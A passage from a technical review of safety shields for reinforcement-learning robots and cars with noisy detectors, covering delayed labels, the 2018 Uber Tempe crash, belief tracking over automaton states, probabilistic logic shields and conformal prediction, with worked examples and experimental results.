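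Computing such a shield directly takes a lot of computation because the number of possible action queues grows exponentially with δ. Cano Córdoba and colleagues use an incremental algorithm that solves the game without delay, discards the states from which the shield cannot guarantee safety, then solves the smaller game with a delay of one step, and so on. For a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing, with steps of half a second, the computation took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps. A pedestrian could move one metre per step, so with a three-step delay the shield had to allow for the pedestrian being up to three metres from where the car last saw them. The car braked earlier as the delay grew and never broke the safety rule. Rounding errors in the model occasionally left the shield with no permitted action.

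The researchers measured how caution affected a robot's score in a grid world where it collects treasure while a child chases it. As the delay grew from zero to three steps, the average score over 2,000 steps fell from 42.5 to 26.8, and the number of interventions rose from 90.9 to 122.0.

A delay-tolerant shield's guarantee assumes that the shield receives every observation, without errors, within δ steps, which a filter does not quite ensure. With independent errors, a 3-of-5 vote fails to confirm a lasting contact within five frames 0.9 per cent of the time, and it may never confirm a brief touch. The shield therefore prevents the harm caused by waiting for labels, but labels that are still wrong after δ steps can cause harm.

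### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the system's interpretation of what was ahead changed.

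| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
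| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed. Each change erased the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. The system also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Voting on each class separately would have had a similar problem. If the detections in five frames are labelled vehicle, unknown, vehicle, unknown and bicycle, no class reaches three votes, even though an object was detected in every frame. Shield designers can avoid this by filtering the proposition that the rule uses, such as "an object is moving into the car's lane", and pooling the evidence for it across all classes.

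The second design choice was to delay emergency braking. When the system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to act. Uber added the delay because it feared false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the system calculated that its maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before impact.

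The pause was probably not decisive, because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that without the pause, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 miles per hour. The system had already lost more than four seconds to the earlier confusion. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking without fully replacing it.

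After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its class changed and allow for people crossing anywhere, and it removed the braking pause. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Because Uber changed several things at once, the simulation does not show how much keeping the history would have helped on its own.

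## Should the shield track one automaton state or a probability for each?

Uber's software kept only one interpretation of the object ahead at a time and discarded the history behind the previous one. An automaton that treats every reported label as correct loses information in a similar way. Its state records whether the gripper is clean or contaminated, but not whether that conclusion came from a clear view or one doubtful frame. The alternative is to track an *automaton-state belief*, a probability distribution over the automaton's possible states given all the labels so far.

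### Updating the belief

Let b(q) be the probability that the automaton was in state q before the current step, and let L̃ be the label that the detectors report. In RM-VLM, Parac, Ardon and colleagues compute the new probability of each state q′ by adding up every way of reaching it:

b′(q′) ∝ Σ_q b(q) · Σ_L P(L | q) · 1[δ(q, L) = q′] · P(L̃ | L)

The inner sum runs over every possible true label L. Its first factor, P(L | q), is the *label prior*, the probability of L in automaton state q before the detectors report anything. The second factor is 1 if L takes the automaton from q to q′ and 0 otherwise. The third, from the *perception model*, is the probability that the detectors report L̃ when the true label is L. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide each result by their total.

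Suppose the gripper is certainly clean and is away from the salad and the sink, so the true label can only be ∅ or {m}. The prior probability of {m} is 5 per cent, and the detector for m has a 90 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

| True label | Next state | Weight if the detector reports m | Weight if it reports nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| {m} | contaminated | 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.0450 | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0050 |
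| ∅ | clean | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 |
| Probability of contaminated | | 0.0450 / 0.0925 ≈ 49% | 0.0050 / 0.9075 ≈ 0.6% |

A tracker that commits to one state has to treat the 49 per cent as either 0 or 100. If it accepts the report, it moves to contaminated. If it accepts the most probable label instead, it stays in clean and ignores every isolated report from this detector, because ∅ always remains slightly more likely. The belief keeps the near-even odds until better evidence arrives. If the robot then goes to the sink, and the detector for w leaves only a 2 per cent chance that no wash took place, the probability of contamination falls from 49 to about 1 per cent.

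The label prior can also encode which propositions occur together. If every object has a colour and a shape, for example, a report of a shape without a colour is probably a mistake. Parac, Ardon and colleagues had a language model write the prior from a description of the environment, and the result matched an expert's prior in 119 of 120 trials. On the task of opening the drawer and window in their robot-arm domain, tracking a belief without the structured prior gave a success rate of 0.49, half that of the full update and lower than that of committing to one state.

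### A decision problem with a hidden part

The theory behind such beliefs comes from two papers by the same group. Li and colleagues (2022) treated the task as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a model of decision-making in which the agent cannot see the whole state. Here, as in the product, the state pairs an environment state with an automaton state. The agent may see the environment state, but the automaton state depends on true labels that the agent never receives. The 2022 paper also covers environments that are only partly visible.

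Li and colleagues (2024) proved that the choice of detector does not change what the best possible policy would do. A detector computes its output from the agent's observations, so an agent with unlimited memory and computing power could compute the same output without it. In practice, a good detector makes the policy much easier to learn. A shield, however, receives only the labels, so its decisions are no more reliable than its detectors.

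Receiving the true labels can change the best policy, but only if part of the environment is hidden. Li and colleagues describe an environment with two equally likely hidden states, one of which holds for the whole episode. The agent earns a reward whenever its action matches the hidden state, but its observations give no information about that state. Without labels, the agent can only guess, and is right half the time. If it received a true label that holds in just one of the two states, it would know the hidden state after one step.

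### Three ways to track the automaton

The 2024 paper compares three methods. The *naive* method feeds the detector's most likely label into the automaton and tracks a single state. *Independent belief updating* keeps a probability for each automaton state and updates these at every step by following the automaton's transitions, weighted by the detector's current label probabilities. *Temporal dependency modelling* uses a neural network with memory to predict the probability of each automaton state from the whole history of observations, without first predicting labels.

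Li and colleagues call a method *consistent* if it would always produce the correct probabilities given an ideal detector. All three methods are consistent when the agent can see the whole environment, because an ideal detector would then never be wrong. When part of the environment is hidden, only temporal dependency modelling is consistent. The naive method fails when the correct probability is 50 per cent, because it tracks only a single state.

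Independent updating fails in a less obvious way. The proof uses an abstract two-state environment, but the argument also applies to the kitchen. Suppose a tray is equally likely to hold raw chicken or tofu, and the robot touches the contents while steam hides them. The correct probability that the gripper is contaminated is 50 per cent. The steam then clears and the camera shows tofu, so the gripper was never contaminated. Independent updating cannot use this information. The new label is ∅, which leaves the contaminated state unchanged, so the probability stays at 50 per cent until the robot washes.

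The update that Parac, Ardon and colleagues use can revise such a belief only if the label prior differs between automaton states. The prior would have to reflect that a robot contaminated by this tray is still touching meat. But a robot that touched chicken an hour ago would no longer be touching meat, and the automaton gives both robots the same state.

### Repeated looks at one object

Independent updating also produces overconfident beliefs when observations are repeated. In Li and colleagues' Gold Mining environment, a robot must dig up gold and carry it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. Suppose the robot gives a cell a 30 per cent chance of containing gold. After one dig there, its belief that it has dug up gold is correctly 30 per cent. After a second dig in the same cell, independent updating raises that belief to 51 per cent, and after k digs to 1 − 0.7ᵏ.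 The correct probability is still 30 per cent, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does.

The mistake is multiplying probabilities that belong to a single uncertain fact. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.7 gives the chance that two separate cells both lack gold, but a second dig in the same cell adds no chance of finding gold.

In the kitchen, the same mistake can make the shield obstructive or unsafe. If the detector for m keeps mistaking one beetroot for meat, independent updating becomes overconfident, as the hidden Markov filter does. With the rates above, the probability of contamination rises from 49 per cent after the first report to 96 per cent after the fifth, so the robot has to wash.

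False certainty about washing is more dangerous. Suppose a contaminated gripper is under a tap that the camera cannot see, and the detector for w gives a 10 per cent chance of washing at every step. If the tap is off, it stays off. Independent updating multiplies the probability of contamination by 0.9 at each step, so after 44 steps it is below 1 per cent, although the correct value is still 90 per cent. If washing is slow, a robot could learn to wait beside a dry sink until the shield lets it go to the salad.

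In Li and colleagues' Kitchen environment, a cleaning robot starts in the foyer of a house and must make sure that the dishes, stove and rubbish are dealt with before it leaves. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done already, but the robot cannot see which are done until it enters the kitchen. Independent updating treats every step in the foyer as a fresh 1/3 chance that a given chore has been done, so the belief that it has been done is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps, or 98 per cent after ten. The trained agents wandered around outside the kitchen and never did the chores.

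One remedy is to count each object only once. Li and colleagues did this in Gold Mining by updating the belief only on the first dig in each cell. They note that the method does not extend to environments with infinitely many similar states, where it is unclear which observations count as repeats. A more general remedy is to add the uncertain fact to the hidden state. In the steam example, the belief would be 50 per cent on "chicken and contaminated" and 50 per cent on "tofu and clean", and seeing tofu would rule out the first pair. However, this can greatly increase the number of combinations to track. With ten objects that may or may not be meat, three automaton states become 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 combinations.

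### What the agents learned

Li and colleagues also used three environments larger than Gold Mining: Traffic Light, Kitchen, and Colour Matching. In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car must touch the pillar of the colour named in an instruction and then enter a portal. For each environment, they recorded 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, with true labels and automaton states, and trained the detectors for all three methods on the same recordings. The table shows how the resulting agents behaved.

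| Environment | Naive | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Digs up nearby pyrite and goes straight to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Faces the light and waits for green | Faces the light and waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Stays outside | Enters and does the chores |
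| Colour Matching | Solves the task | Solves the task | Solves the task |

In all four environments, temporal dependency modelling learned about as fast as an agent with true labels and ended with about as much reward. An agent with memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them. The other two methods' results depended on whether their simplifications suited the task. The naive agent succeeded in Kitchen partly by luck, because "not done" was the more likely label for each chore, which gave the agent a reason to go in and check. More data would not have fixed the failures in Traffic Light and Kitchen, because Li and colleagues kept retraining the detectors there on the agents' own experience.

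Li and colleagues also measured the beliefs directly, by checking how much probability each method gave to the true automaton state on 100 recorded episodes. Temporal dependency modelling was the most accurate in every environment. In Colour Matching, the other two methods tracked the state poorly on these recordings, yet their agents still solved the task. The detectors were least certain when the car was almost close enough to touch a pillar. Li and colleagues think the agents learned to avoid the problem by driving closer. A shield cannot rely on this behaviour, because the policy it supervises may have no incentive to make the labels clearer.

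A further test used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, as the detector for Traffic Light without any training. Given an image of the grid, the model had to name the colour of the cell containing the agent. Its labels gave the naive method and independent updating almost the same accuracy as a detector trained on true labels did. The test used only recorded episodes and images of simple coloured grids.

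Temporal dependency modelling has a serious drawback when a safety rule is transferred. Its network predicts the states of one particular automaton, so a second rule needs a second network, and a new kitchen needs recordings labelled with the true automaton state. Li and colleagues warn that it may perform badly when some transitions are too rare to learn from, and violations should be that rare. The two methods that work from labels can reuse the same detectors for any automaton with the same propositions, but designers who use them have to deal with repeated evidence themselves.

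### Learning the automaton from noisy labels

Tracking a belief over automaton states requires an automaton, and the discussion so far has assumed a correct one. Prob-IRM does not need one in advance, because it learns a reward machine from noisy labels while the agent learns to act. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* and tested it in grid worlds. In October 2026, Parać and colleagues published an extended version that also works in continuous environments.

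Prob-IRM uses Bayes' rule to turn each detector output into a probability that the proposition is true. It then converts each noisy episode into ten definite traces, setting each proposition to true or false at every step by sampling from that probability. A logic-based learning program searches for a small reward machine that gives the right outcome for most of the traces. It may leave a trace unexplained, with a penalty that grows with the number of times the trace occurred, so a rare detector error need not distort the machine. At the end of each episode, the method compares its belief with the known outcome, and it learns a new machine when the average mismatch becomes too large.

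This treatment of rare traces is risky for safety rules, because a real violation may be as rare as a detector error. Parac and colleagues recognise that valid but infrequent behaviour can get lost, so they give successes, failures and unfinished episodes equal total weight and add artificial traces from the machine already in use.

They tested the method on three errands in a grid-world office and three tasks in WaterWorld, where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. In the main experiments, only the detectors for the first items a task required were noisy, and the probability that a detection was correct was 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. Prob-IRM was compared with three alternatives:

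- An agent with a correct hand-written machine also tracked a belief. Prob-IRM ended at about the same level on almost every task and noise level, though it often took longer because it had to learn the machine first. The exception was a four-stop errand at 0.8, where one particularly difficult set of maps pulled its average down.
- A recurrent network had memory but no machine. It never reliably completed the office errands, even with perfect labels. It eventually solved two of the WaterWorld tasks, more slowly than Prob-IRM, and made no progress on the third.
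- An earlier method that also learns a machine, but accepts every label as true, did well on the office errands when the labels were perfect and much worse when they were noisy.

When all detections were correct only 80 per cent of the time, the method's agents did well on errands with up to three stops, began to fail at four and mostly failed at five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful episode with no labelling errors falls exponentially with the number of stops, which leaves too few clean examples to learn from.

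A more realistic test replaced the simulated sensors with simple trained classifiers. Neither Prob-IRM nor the agent with the hand-written machine reached its best performance on the coffee errand with these detectors, although Prob-IRM was only slightly worse. The classifier for the forbidden location was the weakest. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.59, compared with about 0.95 for coffee and mail. These classifiers also give the same answer whenever they receive the same input, so their errors recur at the same places. This may partly explain why the agents struggled, because Prob-IRM uses independent updating.

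The method makes two further assumptions that would be hard to satisfy in a kitchen. It assumes that each proposition's probability depends only on its own detector, so a report of salad cannot lower the probability of meat. It also assumes that the agent knows for certain how each episode ended. Parac and colleagues suggest that a supervising person could judge this. That works for delivering coffee to an office, because the person can see whether it arrived, but a person cannot see whether a salad carries bacteria.

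### Putting the belief into a shield

None of these methods includes a shield, but the shield's rule extends naturally to a belief. For each action, add up the probabilities of the automaton states in which the shield would permit it, and let the action through if the total is high enough:

permitted(x, b) = {a : Σ b(q) ≥ 1 − ε, summing over every q with a ∈ permitted(x, q)}

Here ε is the largest acceptable probability that the true automaton state forbids the action. Suppose ε is 1 per cent and the robot is on the bench. The shield permits the salad only if the probability of the clean state is at least 99 per cent. After one report of meat, the probability of contamination is 49 per cent, so the shield blocks the salad. After one step without a report, the probability of contamination is 0.6 per cent, so the shield permits the salad.

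After two steps without a report, however, the probability of contamination is 1.1 per cent and the shield blocks the salad again. After 100 such steps it would be 42 per cent. The probability rises because the prior gives the robot a 5 per cent chance of touching meat at every step, wherever it is. A better prior would use the robot's position, which the shield already has, and allow contact with meat only at the tray. Steps on the bench would then leave the probability unchanged, provided the map is right about where the meat is.

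A threshold on a belief can also leave the robot stuck on the shelf above the salad bowl, where the shield permits withdrawal only in the clean state. If the detector reports m there, the probability of clean drops to 51 per cent under the original prior, and the robot has no permitted action. The violation state can block the robot more gradually, because under independent updating its probability never decreases. If doubtful reports of s add 0.01 per cent per step, the total passes 1 per cent after about 100 steps and the shield blocks every action. Designers could avoid this by leaving the violation state out of the sum, rescaling the other probabilities, and having a person inspect the salad when the probability of violation becomes high.

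Even with an accurate belief, the shield limits only the risk of each action. If the robot touches salad 200 times in a shift, with just under a 1 per cent chance of contaminating it each time, it will contaminate about two salads on average.

There is no direct evidence on how well such a shield would work. Li and colleagues measured reward and the accuracy of the belief, and Parac and colleagues measured reward, but neither group counted violations. Traffic Light comes closest because it penalises running a red light, but the published results give the agents' total reward and a description of their behaviour, not the number of red lights they ran. An agent can earn a high average reward while occasionally breaking a rule. The experiments are good evidence that a belief preserves information that a single state discards, but weaker evidence that a fixed threshold on that belief would keep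 people safe.

### Wrong numbers in the belief

The belief depends on the label prior and the detectors' error rates, but it does not show when they are wrong. The table repeats the first kitchen step with one number changed at a time. A shield that still used the original numbers would calculate 49 and 0.6 per cent in every row.

| Actual conditions | True probability of contamination after a report of m | True probability after no report |
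|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 49% | 0.6% |
| Meat contact on 30% of steps instead of 5% | 89% | 4.3% |
| Meat contact on 0.5% of steps | 8% | 0.05% |
| Detection rate of 60% instead of 90% | 39% | 2.2% |
| False-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% | 19% | 0.7% |

Two of these errors are dangerous. If the robot moves to a kitchen that handles much more meat, or if poor lighting lowers the detection rate, the shield will permit the salad after a step without a report even though the true probability of contamination is above the shield's 1 per cent limit. If the assumed prior is too high or the assumed false-alarm rate is too low, the shield will overestimate the danger after a report and require unnecessary washes.

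The published experiments do not show how much such errors matter. Parac and colleagues took their priors from how often each proposition occurred in the test environment. In a new kitchen, the designers would have to measure these frequencies as well as the detectors' error rates. They could also replace each number with a range and allow an action only if it passes the threshold for every value in that range. This would protect against moderate errors but block more actions.

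## Can a shield weigh actions by their probability of being safe?

A shield that puts a threshold on a belief still either allows or blocks each action. With a 1 per cent threshold, it treats an action with a 1.1 per cent chance of harm the same as one certain to cause it. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, proposed weighting actions by their probability of being safe instead. Their shield applies to agents whose policy gives each action a probability and draws one at random. The more dangerous an action appears, the more the shield lowers its probability.

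### From detector outputs to a new policy

The shield contains a short program in ProbLog, a language in which facts and rules have probabilities. Detectors supply the probabilities of the facts, and an engineer writes the rules. In a driving example from Yang and colleagues, the detector gives an 80 per cent probability of an obstacle ahead, and a rule gives a 90 per cent chance of a crash if the car accelerates towards it. The program calculates that accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield needs rules only for what affects safety, whereas many other shields need a model of the whole environment.

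Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and P(safe | s, a) the program's answer for that action. The policy's overall probability of acting safely is

P_π(safe | s) = Σ_a P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s),

and the shielded policy is

π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / P_π(safe | s).

This is Bayes' rule. It gives the probability that the agent chose each action, on the condition that the choice was safe.

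Suppose a policy assigns probability 0.8 to accelerating and 0.2 to braking, and the program assigns these actions probabilities 0.2 and 0.99 of being safe. Then P_π(safe | s) is 0.16 + 0.198 = 0.358, and the shielded probability of accelerating is 0.16/0.358, or about 45 per cent. The table compares this with hard thresholds on the same probabilities.

| Shield | Accelerates | Brakes | Chance of harm at this step |
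|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| Reweighting | 45% | 55% | 36% |
| Blocks any action with more than a 5% risk | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| Blocks any action with more than a 0.5% risk | Blocked | Blocked | Stuck state |

Reweighting nearly halves the risk, but the car still accelerates almost half the time. The shield multiplies the odds of accelerating by 0.2/0.99, about a fifth, whatever the policy, so a policy that accelerated 99 per cent of the time would still do so 95 per cent of the time with the shield.

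Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original. The improvement equals the variance of the actions' safety probabilities under the policy, divided by P_π(safe | s), so the shield changes nothing if every action is equally dangerous. The proof measures safety by the program's own probabilities. If the detector overlooks the obstacle and gives it a probability of 0.1 per cent, the program may calculate that accelerating is 99.9 per cent safe, and safer than braking. The shield then makes the car slightly more likely to accelerate.

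*Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) applies these shields to games with several players. Chatterji and Acar point out that the shields make a policy safer in expectation but do not guarantee safety at any single step. A probabilistic shield becomes a hard shield only where the program gives some actions a safety probability of exactly zero, which a learned detector rarely justifies.

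### Training through the shield

Policy-gradient methods improve a policy by calculating how a small change to each weight of its neural network would affect the expected reward. A shield that rejects actions can disrupt this calculation, because the agent's actions come from the shielded policy but the learner updates the original policy as though it had produced them without the shield. Yang and colleagues note that this mismatch can produce a poor policy even when the shield has perfect information.

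The reweighting formula uses only addition, multiplication and division, and the ProbLog program compiles into a circuit of similar operations. Both are therefore differentiable, so the learner can improve the shielded policy directly.

Yang and colleagues also add a penalty of −ln P_π⁺(safe | s), scaled by a coefficient. In the driving example, the shielded policy is safe with probability 0.64, so the penalty is 0.45 before scaling. If the original policy accelerated 50 per cent of the time instead of 80, the penalty would fall to 0.15. Training therefore makes the original policy more cautious. Because the program rates every available action, the policy can learn to avoid a dangerous action without trying it.

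The same derivatives could train the detectors, but training could then reduce the penalty by making them detect fewer obstacles. Yang and colleagues avoided this by training the detectors first and keeping them fixed. Training through logic can also distort probabilities. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024), van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues prove that common loss functions push networks towards overconfidence when the networks treat propositions as independent. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) disputes that criticism.

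### Experiments with noisy detectors

Yang and colleagues tested the shield on two versions of each of three games. In Stars the agent collects stars and avoids stationary fires, in Pacman the fires move, and in Car Racing the car must stay off the grass. The noisy detectors were small image networks with over 99 per cent accuracy on 100 validation images. The main baseline was a shield that rounded every detector output to 0 or 1 and rejected unsafe actions. A variant of this baseline occasionally accepted an action at random.

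Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, and the researchers repeated every experiment five times. The table shows total violations during training with noisy detectors, scaled from 0 to 1 for each game.

| Game | No shield | Rejection | Rejection with random acceptance | Reweighting and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, reliable actions | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Stars, unreliable actions | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
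| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The probabilistic shield had an average violation score of 0.33, compared with 0.55 for rejection and 0.78 for no shield. Its average reward score was also slightly higher than rejection's, at 0.68 against 0.62. But it still allowed many violations. In Pacman with one ghost, where a score of 1 stood for 7,000 violations, its score of 0.65 means about 4,500.

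Detector noise explains little of the probabilistic shield's advantage over rejection. With perfect detectors, rejection averaged 0.58 and the probabilistic shield 0.34, almost the same as with noisy ones. Reweighting without the penalty averaged 0.49 with noisy detectors, so most of the improvement over rejection came from the penalty. The gap was widest in Car Racing, where the detectors pick up nearby grass but not the car's speed. These results are better evidence that training with a safety penalty helps than that reweighting works well despite wrong labels.

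### Looking several steps ahead

A ProbLog program can look more than one step ahead if an engineer adds rules for how the environment changes. In Pacman, increasing the look-ahead from one step to three reduced the violation score from 0.82 to 0.57, but it also increased the circuit size from 116 to 8,246. With four steps, the circuit size was 373,676. Evaluation time rose from 0.01 seconds with one step to 27 seconds with four.

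Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, estimate the longer-term risk from experience instead. Their agent chooses between *options*, which are behaviours lasting several steps, such as driving to the next junction. The safety of an option o is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps:

P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s₀, a₀) · P(safe | s₁, a₁) · … ]

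An option with five steps that are each 95 per cent safe is therefore 77 per cent safe. The shield reweights options by this probability, using the same formula as for single actions.

A second network, the *safety critic*, learns to predict the product of the safety probabilities of an option's steps. After each step, the method multiplies that step's safety probability by the critic's estimate for the rest of the option, or by 1 if the option has ended. It then moves the critic's previous estimate towards the result. The critic needs no model of the environment and can learn before or during policy training.

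Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. In half the episodes, pedestrians occupied the shortest route to the goal. On the smaller of two maps, the car also had a 30 per cent chance at each step of repeating its previous action, so braking late could fail. On that map, option shielding produced 75 per cent fewer violations than the one-step probabilistic shield when the critic learned during training, and 98 per cent fewer when the critic had learned beforehand. In the second case, option shielding had the advantage of extra experience that the one-step shield did not have.

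The larger map required a long detour. The agent with the one-step shield committed few violations but never learned to reach the goal. The agent with option shielding reached it with 87 per cent fewer violations than an unshielded agent using the same options, even when the critic learned during training.

All these tests used correct rules and noise-free sensors, so they do not show how option shielding handles wrong labels. Like independent updating, multiplying the steps' probabilities wrongly treats one lasting uncertainty as a new risk at every step.

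### Adding the automaton's memory

The programs in these driving and grid-world experiments judge an action mainly from current detector readings, but the kitchen rule also depends on whether the gripper touched meat earlier. To handle this rule, the program would need an additional fact for the automaton state, with probabilities from the automaton-state belief b, and rules for what the ordinary shield permits in each state. An action's weight would then be the total probability of the automaton states that permit it, which is the sum that a belief shield compares with 1 − ε. If the program checked only whether the next step breaks the kitchen rule, a contaminated gripper could move to the shelf and then slip into the salad.

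Suppose the robot is on the bench with a 49 per cent probability of contamination, and its policy chooses the salad and the sink equally often. The weights are 0.51 for the salad and 1 for the sink, so the robot still reaches for the salad 34 per cent of the time. A belief shield with a 1 per cent limit would block that action.

The program must also update b after every step. This running belief needs only one number per automaton state, whereas including the whole history in the program would make the circuit grow with every step. *NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) updates such a belief much as Neural Reward Machines do, but from a separate probability for each proposition. In its example, a driver must not go fast in the step after being tired or finding the road blocked. If the detectors first give probabilities of 0.8 for "tired" and 0.3 for "blocked", the restriction applies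 at the next step with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. If the probability of "fast" at that step is 0.3, the violation state has probability 0.86 × 0.3, or about 26 per cent.

*Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* (2024) offers another method, which uses logical rules to link one time step to the next. Either method could supply the missing memory, but the experiments on probabilistic logic shields did not include an automaton. NeSyA's update is also a form of independent updating, so it too is overconfident about repeated views.

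### Choosing between weights and thresholds

Reweighting avoids most stuck states because it leaves the agent an action whenever the policy gives some probability to one that might be safe. In the example of the shelf above the salad bowl, the robot can only withdraw, so reweighting leaves that action's probability at 1. The robot can move, but the shield does not reduce the risk of a slip.

Both kinds of shield depend on calibrated detectors. Suppose an obstacle is ahead in 80 per cent of scenes like the current one, but the detector gives it a probability of only 10 per cent. If accelerating is dangerous only when there is an obstacle, the program calculates that it is 90 per cent safe. Reweighting then reduces the actual risk only from 64 to 63 per cent. A shield with a 5 per cent limit on estimated risk would still block acceleration, but would allow it if the detector's output fell to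 4 per cent.

Small risks also accumulate under either method. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that no shield can always keep the total risk within a chosen limit while permitting every policy that respects the limit. Suppose the limit is 50 per cent and a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a button that always causes harm. A policy that presses the button in only one room respects the limit. But when the agent is about to press a button, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room. If the shield permits the button in both rooms, the total risk can reach 100 per cent.

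The same work constructs shields that do limit the total risk. These shields start by permitting only the safest actions, and add others only if the most dangerous policy they would then allow stays within the limit. This requires a model of the environment with correct probabilities, which a ProbLog program with unreliable input labels does not provide.

Designers can also combine the two methods, using a cost-based threshold to remove the most dangerous actions and reweighting to choose among the rest. Reweighting with the penalty is a sensible way to train in a simulator, where violations harm nobody. In a working kitchen, the robot would still reach for the salad a third of the time when there is an even chance that the salad is contaminated. It therefore needs the threshold as well, even if it sometimes gets stuck.

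## Can sets of possible labels restore the guarantee?

Thresholds and reweighting both rely on the detectors' probabilities. *Conformal prediction* relies on them less. It turns a detector's scores into a set of possible labels that contains the true label with a probability the designers choose, even if the scores are badly calibrated. A shield can then permit only the actions that are safe for every label in the set. However, this guarantee depends on an assumption about the data that a shield tends to violate.

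### From scores to sets

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets out the standard procedure. Suppose the kitchen's detector gives each image four scores, one for each possible label, that add up to 1. The designers want sets that miss the true label at most 1 per cent of the time, so the error rate α is 0.01.

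1. They collect n labelled images that played no part in training. Here n is 499.
2. For each image, they compute 1 minus the score that the detector gave to the true label. A high result means the detector was badly wrong.
3. They sort the results from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 495th. Call its value q̂, and suppose it is 0.93.
4. For each new image, the set contains every label that scores at least 1 − q̂, which is 0.07.

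If a new image scores 0.80 for ∅, 0.15 for {m}, 0.04 for {s} and 0.01 for {w}, the set contains ∅ and {m}. If it scores 0.98 for ∅, the set contains only ∅.

The proof requires the calibration images and the new image to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new image's result is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 500 among all the results. The set contains the true label whenever that rank is 495 or lower, so the probability that it contains the true label is 495/500, or 99 per cent. In general, this probability, called the *coverage*, lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if no results tie.

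The guarantee holds even with a poor detector, but the sets are larger. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the sets are random too, and just large enough to reach the promised coverage. The number of calibration images matters more. With fewer than 1/α − 1 of them (99 in this example), the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list, so every set must contain every label. Even with 499 images, the real error rate can be anywhere between about 0.3 and 2 per cent, depending on which images are drawn.

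### What the average hides

The guaranteed coverage is an average over all images, and few of them show raw meat. If the gripper touches meat on 1 per cent of steps, sets that never contain {m} can reach 99 per cent coverage, just as a detector that never reports meat can reach 99 per cent accuracy. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple procedure tends to give too little coverage to hard groups of images and too much to easy ones.

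The designers can avoid this by calibrating each label separately. The threshold for {m} then comes only from images in which the gripper touches meat, so the sets contain {m} in 99 per cent of those cases. This takes at least 99 images of meat contact, which means labelling about 9,900 frames if they are picked at random.

The 99 per cent guarantee is also an average over sets of every size. A set with all four labels is never wrong, but it may leave the shield with no action to permit. If half the sets are like that, the other half, on which the robot acts, can be wrong 2 per cent of the time without breaking the guarantee.

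### A shield that reads sets

The shield that Scarbro and colleagues propose applies conformal prediction to the environment's state instead of its label. It starts from an ordinary shield designed for perfect perception. If C is the set of states the agent may be in, then

permitted(C) = the actions that belong to permitted(x) for every x in C.

The designers don't need to model how the camera produces images or how the network processes them. They can compute the permitted actions for every set in advance, or only for the sets that occur. The second option is attractive because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states.

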